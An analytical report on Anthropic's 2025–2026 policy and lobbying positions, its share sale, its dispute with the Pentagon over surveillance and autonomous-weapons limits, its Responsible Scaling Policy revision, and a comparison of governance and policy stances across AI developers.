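Spread over two years, the $200 million defence contract came to $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The administration could cause much larger losses by restricting Anthropic's sales to other customers.

The Trump administration took two measures in 2026 that restricted Anthropic's business. A supply-chain-risk designation limited the use of its products in defence work, and a separate export-control directive led the company to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for all customers. Neither measure was an official response to Anthropic's views on state law. But a company that has angered the White House over one issue has reason to fear how officials will use their discretion on another.

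Anthropic told prospective shareholders about this danger. In early October 2026, before the prospectus was public, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the company's warning that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and harm its reputation. In the public version, Anthropic was more explicit about the cause, writing that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety. Axios, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), took this to mean targeting by the Trump administration and wrote that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour.

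Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, especially if they sell to the government. But few tell investors that the government may single them out for their opinions. Such a warning also gives managers some legal protection, since shareholders who were told of a risk will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them.

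According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. If that happened, some of the laws Anthropic supports could reduce its value even if the White House never retaliated.

Few investors have taken sides publicly. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist on Microsoft's board, defended Anthropic after Sacks attacked it in October 2025, and Microsoft agreed to invest in the company a month later. 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly declined to invest in early 2026 for ideological reasons that included Anthropic's lobbying for regulation. Founders Fund, which the Trump supporter Peter Thiel co-founded, helped lead the Series G round at about the same time.

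If the report about 1789 Capital is accurate, Anthropic lost at least one investor because of its stance, but others quickly took its place. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while the company was in open conflict with the administration. The valuation might have risen further without the conflict, but managers had little reason to think the stance was making it hard to raise money.

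### Asking for stricter rules during the share sale

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus. Nine days later, the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. This request contradicted Trump's, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any federal law overriding state laws had to be "at least as strong" as the framework it was proposing, and that the override had to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. It also wrote that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic was therefore asking for much more in exchange for overriding state laws than Amodei had a year earlier.

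The framework would give governments the power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if their developers also exceeded a set level of revenue or research spending. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. A penalty of 1 per cent of revenue would cost Anthropic about $670 million at its recent revenue pace, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

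In an essay published with the framework, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These proposals were expensive for a company about to sell shares, because blocking a new model could cost its developer months of sales. The proposals would also have applied to Anthropic's main competitors, which reduces the commercial disadvantage but not the compliance costs.

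Anthropic then openly disagreed with Google and other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported. The state Senate wanted to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quoted a post by Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, saying that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety". OpenAI's policy executives wrote to lawmakers to object.

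Anthropic contradicted Google about two months before the flotation, while Google could still withhold billions of dollars in conditional funding. This is better evidence of independence than the SB 53 endorsement, because outside evaluations every four months would be a real burden and Google's opposition was known. Nobody has shown that Google asked Anthropic to change its position.

### The leaked draft bill

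On 16 October 2026, ten days before Anthropic released its prospectus, *Politico* published the confidential federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. In several places, the bill was weaker than those proposals.

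Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

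The draft would also override some state laws, a step Anthropic had opposed in 2025. The table compares the draft with the moratorium. Details of the draft come from Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and from Hashim.

| | Moratorium of 2025 | Anthropic's draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Most laws regulating AI | Laws on advanced AI that cover disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
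| State laws left alone | General laws that treat AI like other technology | Child-safety and civil-rights laws, among others |
| Federal rules offered in exchange | None | Outside evaluations and a court procedure for blocking models |
| States' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Mostly suspended for ten years | Removed |

The draft was much narrower than the moratorium and offered federal rules in return, so Anthropic did not simply reverse itself. Amodei had been willing to let federal law replace state law since his first essay on the subject. But the draft would have overridden SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had supported. It would probably also have overridden the Massachusetts evaluation rule, which Anthropic was defending against Google at about the time it circulated the draft.

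To meet Anthropic's own condition, the draft had to be as strong as the June framework, but it was weaker on blocking models. In June Amodei had wanted governments to stop the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the draft, the government would have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model.

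The main alternative before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. According to Hashim, Anthropic's bill handled pre-emption much as the FRONTIER Act did. The important difference was that Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

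Critics also attacked the draft's federal rules. Bullock said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so any stronger rule would require a new act of Congress. Hashim did say the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research.

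Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that since 2024 the company had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". He promised to revise the pre-emption wording so that states clearly kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic called the original wording "not precise enough".

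Cimino was less definite about the other complaints. He welcomed further discussion of the limits on blocking models and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California law. He also explained that some members of Congress would not pass any AI bill unless it limited regulation. A company that wants a federal law may therefore have to offer them some pre-emption. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was Anthropic's opening offer, so the company should have asked for more than it expected to get.

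### Fear of investors or fear of the government

Hashim suggested that the draft was weak not only because of general business interests but also because the executive branch had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted to protect itself. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

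The draft's text offers some support for this explanation. Anthropic had to take two models offline because of a government directive, so it has good reason to want a judge to review the next such directive. The lack of licensing for evaluators also fits, because licensing would let the administration choose who inspected Anthropic. Investors would want the same protections, so the draft may have served their interests without any of them asking for it.

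The limits on states are harder to explain as a response to Donald Trump, since a judge in Massachusetts doesn't add to the threat he poses to the company. Anthropic had a principled reason to prefer federal control, because it thought one national authority should hold the power to block models. But a company about to sell shares would also benefit from facing one possible veto instead of fifty, and nothing in the draft distinguishes between the two motives. A record of who asked for this clause, and when, would help settle this.

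### Pacing the frontier

A month before the leak, Amodei had made his most expensive proposal so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models because research on preventing harm could not keep up. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace, and cooperation with China on safety alongside export controls.

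Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with much of the diagnosis but did not trust Amodei to act on it. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter post about the article, he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also criticised Amodei's comparison between evaluators and bank regulators, because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties.

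The prospectus gives Karpf's argument some support. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would on its own accept evaluators, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also took it to mean that the company's central plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its competitors if that plan failed. Investors were therefore buying shares in a company whose chief executive wanted to limit the activity its business plan depended on.

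Amodei turned the September essay into a plan for legislation in November, the month of the flotation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five elements that a federal law should contain:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.
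4. Speed limits would prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.
5. Government would have a role in pacing the most advanced development, including the power to block risky training.

The speed limit could be the most expensive of these for Anthropic. Amodei suggested making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic could still sell the stronger model during the wait, but the next one would arrive later.

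Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. At the same rate, it would reach about $24.4 billion the next quarter, so a delay that stopped all growth for that quarter would cost about $7.6 billion in sales. The true figure would be lower, because much of the growth comes from customers using existing models more. Competitors would also have to wait, and the rule might help Anthropic by making it harder for them to catch up.

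Amodei went further than Cimino on pre-emption. He wrote that federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm merely because they had complied with the new law. If Congress followed these principles, Anthropic would face federal rules, stricter state rules and lawsuits. The draft Anthropic had circulated a few weeks earlier would have spared it some of the state rules.

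Amodei cited Anthropic's record as evidence of his sincerity, writing that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Anthropic did start working with embedded evaluators before any law required it, and Amodei announced further voluntary steps in the November essay. But Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the same term he had used for Anthropic's strategy fourteen months earlier.

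### Whether the flotation changed the position

Anthropic consistently preferred a federal standard from June 2025 onwards, but its public demands grew. At first Amodei would have accepted a federal transparency rule in place of state laws. By June 2026 Anthropic also called for audits and the power to block models, and by November Amodei wanted speed limits as well and opposed most pre-emption. Anthropic's public positions became stricter as the share sale approached, but they should have become milder if fear of investors had been driving them.

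This is less impressive than it would have been a year earlier, because the politics had changed. According to Bullock, Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. The White House later issued an accord on superintelligence that called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei. Opposing the moratorium in June 2025 probably risked offending the government more than asking for stricter rules did in November 2026.

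The draft bill, however, is the clearest sign that Anthropic's position softened before the flotation. Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices and did not expect the public to read it, so it may show what the company would have settled for better than Amodei's essays do. But compromise with Congress and fear of the administration can explain the softening at least as well as shareholder pressure can. Anthropic also promised to strengthen the bill before the shares went on sale, which it would have been less likely to do if investors had insisted on the weaker text.

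Anthropic made this promise in response to criticism from safety advocates. There is no public sign that the trustees or the directors they had elected reviewed the draft before it went to Congress, although it dealt with the kind of catastrophic risk the Trust exists to consider. Amodei had opposed the moratorium when Trust-elected directors held two of five board seats, but his own long-standing views are enough to explain that. The trustees had a good opportunity to ask for a stronger bill while the draft was private, if they wanted one.

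## Two decisions of February 2026: military use and the safety policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy, which no longer committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Two days later Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, although officials had threatened to blacklist the company. The first decision changed voluntary rules and the second concerned a contract, so neither was a position on legislation. But in both cases Anthropic had a stated principle that could cost it a lot of business, and reporters learned what some investors wanted while the Pentagon dispute was still going on.

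### Two limits on military use

Anthropic signed its $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The military used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

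The Pentagon wanted to remove such exceptions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". According to Albergotti's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026), defence officials considered Anthropic's exceptions unnecessary because the uses they covered were already illegal.

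Amodei disagreed about surveillance. He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable, so Anthropic might one day drop this limit without abandoning the reason for it.

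Officials threatened to stop using Claude, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He announced his refusal the day before the Pentagon's deadline of Friday 27 February. That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

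### What the refusal put at risk

The contract was worth roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The designation was a much larger threat, because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said it would require government contractors to stop using Claude in every part of their business. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

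Business customers provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $19 billion a year in early March, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). If Hegseth's interpretation had driven away a tenth of the revenue from business customers, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year.

The refusal also brought Anthropic new users. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic had a record number of sign-ups on the Monday after the deadline. But Amodei could not have counted on this when he refused, and consumer downloads would not have made up for losing many large corporate customers.

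### What investors asked for

On 4 March, Reuters cited seven unnamed people in reporting that investors were trying to calm the dispute. Mathews interviewed six investors for *Fortune* a day later, some of whom agreed to be named.

| Investor | What it reportedly did or thought | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei; he declined to take Anthropic's side when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth | Unnamed sources |
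| Lightspeed and Iconiq | Contacted Anthropic's executives; discussed possible solutions with other investors | Unnamed sources |
| Alpha Funds | Respected the limits, but wanted Anthropic to be realistic about America's adversaries | Interview with J.D. Russell |
| Amerocap | Disagreed with Anthropic's position | Interview with Jacques Tohme |
| 3LB Seed Capital | Supported Amodei | Article by Alberto Emprin |
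| 3 Comma Capital | Thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the company | Patrick Hable's comments to *Fortune* |

The investors in the Reuters account told Anthropic's executives that they still supported the company but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. They were mainly trying to prevent a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors, and some also approached their own contacts in the Trump administration. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

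None of these reports describes an investor asking Anthropic to drop either limit. An investor could have wanted Amodei to keep both and be more polite. Anthropic might also have accepted different wording, since Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But because the government was demanding unrestricted lawful use, asking Anthropic to settle quickly also meant, in practice, asking it to consider a concession.

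The evidence that investors contacted Anthropic is good, though not conclusive. Mathews relied on Reuters for what Amazon, Lightspeed and Iconiq did, so her article is not independent confirmation. Albergotti separately learned of Jassy's meeting with Hegseth from two people briefed on it, and Amazon declined to comment to him. None of the large investors has publicly described what it asked Anthropic to do. The investors who spoke openly to Mathews were not among the largest of the roughly 270 shareholders.

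Jassy's silence with Hegseth is hard to interpret. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic, but it also delivered Claude to the government's classified systems and had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked investors to stay quiet. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, did write to the Pentagon expressing concern about the designation, but its letter did not name Anthropic or defend the two limits.

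This is the most direct public evidence of investor pressure on Anthropic over a stated principle. Investors had a financial reason to object, some contacted the company, and Anthropic kept its limits. The reported contacts came in the days around and after the deadline, so they are better evidence of whether Anthropic would back down than of why it first refused.

Amodei made some effort to satisfy the investors. On 3 March he told them that Anthropic would keep looking for a solution with the Pentagon, and Reuters reported that some talks were continuing. But the designation letter arrived on 4 March, and the next day he announced that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. The company raised another $65 billion less than three months later, so any frustration among investors did not prevent it from getting new capital.

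Governance may have helped Anthropic resist, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The Trust had probably elected three of the six directors, and nobody has reported what the board or the trustees said about the dispute. Some investors gave Reuters a different reason why Amodei could not back down. If he appeared to give in, they said, he would alienate a core group of employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Employees would have had just as much power to leave a company without the Trust.

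Anthropic's finances also limited what investors could threaten, because it had announced its $30 billion Series G round two weeks before the refusal. But it still had reason to care what investors thought, since it was arranging for employees to sell shares to them and would need buyers for its expected flotation.

### The litigation

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security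 risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had already criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors.

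The request was still pending on 20 November, the day after public trading in Anthropic's shares began. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore sold its shares while the designation was still in force, without promising investors that it would end the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

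### The pause commitment and what replaced it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, required stronger protection against misuse and theft before the company released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

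That commitment was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception through earlier versions of the policy. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, though, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding.

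Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Issue | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards for a dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception for competitors applied | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection already in place against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
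| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Longer-term safety work | Safeguards required at each level of capability | Public goals that do not bind the company |
| Public account of risk | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |

Suppose Anthropic develops a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one and cannot show that the model is safe. If no competitor is close to having such a model, Anthropic has promised to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all the competitors with similar models have strong safeguards, it has promised to wait until its safeguards match theirs. But if one competitor is close to having such a model and lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies.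 Anthropic could release its model and explain in a risk report why it thought the benefits justified the danger.

### Competition, regulation and commercial pressure

Anthropic mainly argued that its own restraint might not make the world safer. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests for dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone.

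Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave the lack of regulation less weight. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he described it as old news and said the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

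The policy would require a pause or slowdown if staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave them a reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky wrote that such a finding "could be extremely damaging to the company". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of this, but he had felt pressure to do so. Removing the requirement might make the company's risk assessments more honest, but it also removes the protection the requirement was meant to provide.

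Critics thought Anthropic was giving in to commercial pressure. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, which was founded on ideals of openness but turned more commercial after taking billions from Microsoft. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not keep one.

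Karnofsky's essay provides some evidence for the commercial explanation. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he thought very burdensome rules provoke a backlash against safety work. He also expected that a pause by Anthropic would probably make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. His reasoning therefore took account of investors as potential funders of competitors, but he did not mention any investor asking for the change.

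The timing does not suggest that any particular funder prompted the revision. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, before the Gulf funds invested and a year before the Series G round. His argument about competitors would also apply to an AI company with a guaranteed income and no investors, which could still fall behind by pausing. But a pause was much more dangerous to Anthropic because it had to keep earning revenue and raising capital, while such a company could survive the loss of sales.

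Williams and Freund were at first mainly negative about the revision but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should do more to secure regulation that bound every company. Anthropic's June proposal to let governments block dangerous models was a step in that direction.

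### What the board and the Trust had to approve

The revision needed more formal approval than the decision about the Pentagon is known to have received. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 announcement, describes much the same procedure. The trustees could therefore give their opinion on the removal of the pause commitment, but could not veto it.

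Directors elected by the Trust did not have a majority either, since Anthropic announced that majority only in April. The Trust had probably elected three of the six directors. If all six voted, those three could have blocked the proposal by voting together, unless the chief executive broke the tie. No account of the vote or of the trustees' advice is public, so the trustees may have supported the revision, opposed it or secured changes to it.

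The new policy did give the Trust a larger role in some later decisions. If Anthropic's case for proceeding with a risky model relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The chief executive and one officer can approve other reports by themselves. According to Signal and Syntax, version 3.2 of the policy, in April, also let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

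This could be a real check, because it applies when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. A trustee with no Anthropic shares could refuse to accept that a competitor's recklessness justified releasing a dangerous model. But Anthropic's managers write the report and could play down how much their argument depended on competitors. The board can also rewrite the rule after merely consulting the trustees. Revising the policy is not especially hard, since Anthropic changed it four more times between April and July, according to the changelog in the July edition.

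### Why Anthropic kept one principle and loosened the other

The same founders, directors and trustees were in place for both decisions, so the governance structure alone cannot explain why the decisions turned out differently. But Anthropic probably had much less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by keeping the pause commitment. The refusal put a small contract and an uncertain share of business sales at risk, while keeping the commitment could have stopped Anthropic from developing better models for years, which might have ended its position as a leading AI company.

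Anthropic also treated competition differently in the two cases. It argued that pausing would achieve little if other developers carried on. It could have made a similar argument for accepting the Pentagon's terms, since OpenAI was ready to take its place and a less careful supplier might have allowed more. Amodei instead wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. One reason may be that a company can refuse to take part in surveillance whatever its competitors do, but making AI development safe depends on them too.

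Investors expected Anthropic to lose staff and customers if it retreated from its limits on surveillance and weapons, because both could easily understand what had changed. The pause commitment was harder to understand and already had an exception, so Anthropic could loosen it with less risk of losing either. The revision removed a possible obstacle to growth, and investors who wanted growth did not have to ask for the change.

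Anthropic loosened the safety policy, on which the trustees had a formal right to be consulted, and kept its position in the Pentagon dispute, in which they had no known role. The trustees may well have agreed with Karnofsky that the old commitment was a mistake. If they did object, they did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise most likely to cost investors money.

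## Comparison across companies and over time

If governance protected Anthropic's stances from investors, companies with different governance should have taken different positions, and Anthropic's own positions should have changed as the Trust chose more of the company's directors. The public record allows a rough test of both predictions.

### Five developers and three questions of law

The table covers positions that companies took in their own names, because a trade group's letter may not reflect what each member wants.

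| | Legal form | Who controls the board | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | The Trust elects a majority; the founders decide the rest | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Acceptable only in exchange for a strong federal law |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary until October 2025, then a PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation appoints every director | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025 |
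| Google | Ordinary corporation, owned by Alphabet | Two founders hold most of Alphabet's votes | Opposed it | No known position | Supported it for laws on advanced models |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Opposed it | No known position | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year moratorium |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, ordinary company from May 2024 | Elon Musk | Supported it | No known position | No known position |

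Anthropic and OpenAI both have boards bound to a mission, but they disagreed about SB 1047. Besides Anthropic, the only company in the table that favoured the bill was xAI, which had no such board.

Protection from shareholders does not predict the companies' positions either. Outside investors could not have outvoted Zuckerberg at Meta, or Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, so they could not have forced either company to oppose SB 1047. The founders evidently opposed the bill themselves. Google had also stated a principle when it went public in 2004. Ortutay recalls that its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding and which critics accuse the company of abandoning.

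### OpenAI's stronger mandate

On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to the mission than Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compared the two companies' charters before Anthropic's share sale. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, while Anthropic's directors may always weigh profit against it. OpenAI's foundation can also veto major transactions, whereas Anthropic's Trust only receives notice of some.

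A safety committee within OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must choose to intervene.

OpenAI adopted these rules in October 2025. Before that, a nonprofit board controlled the whole company, and investors could not vote to remove it. Yet on 21 August 2024, the day Amodei wrote his favourable letter about SB 1047, OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener opposing the bill and arguing that the federal government should regulate advanced AI. In 2026, while the mission-only rule was in force, OpenAI's policy executives objected to the Massachusetts bill about outside evaluations.

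If a mission-bound board were enough to produce support for safety laws, OpenAI should have supported them at least as much as Anthropic did. However, its directors may have believed that the two bills would harm the mission. It is also unclear whether a letter to a legislator counts as a safety matter under the charter, or whether the directors discussed either bill.

A defender of mission-bound boards could answer that OpenAI's board had already lost a fight with staff and investors. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had left by the time OpenAI took a position on SB 1047. Their replacements had the same legal powers but knew what had happened to their predecessors. OpenAI's opposition to the bill may therefore show how a mission-bound board behaves after such a defeat.

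OpenAI's current arrangement has another weakness that Anthropic's lacks, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not serve as directors. OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by keeping some foundation directors off the commercial board. One is Paul Christiano, an original Anthropic trustee, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

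OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience in fundraising to keep its nonprofit in control. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's view that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". A company can thus make this trade-off and still oppose the bills that Anthropic supported.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study foundation-owned companies, think structure matters more than this. They argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic exists mainly to pursue safe AI, so its managers judge a contract by whether it serves that aim. Since its restructuring, OpenAI can earn profits from a contract and give some of them to its charitable parent. It can therefore defend a Pentagon deal as a way to pay for medical research, an argument Anthropic cannot make.

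This could help explain why the two companies responded differently to the Pentagon in February 2026, four months after OpenAI restructured, but not why they disagreed over SB 1047 fourteen months before the restructuring. Eldar and Ørberg also infer from the Pentagon dispute that investors would use their power to amend the Trust only in extreme circumstances. But no investor is known to have tried to use that power, so the dispute is little evidence of when they would.

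### Musk's support for SB 1047

When Musk wrote on 26 August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, xAI had already given up its public benefit status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC and state records, dates the change to May 2024. xAI had held the status for about a year. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the status required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report.

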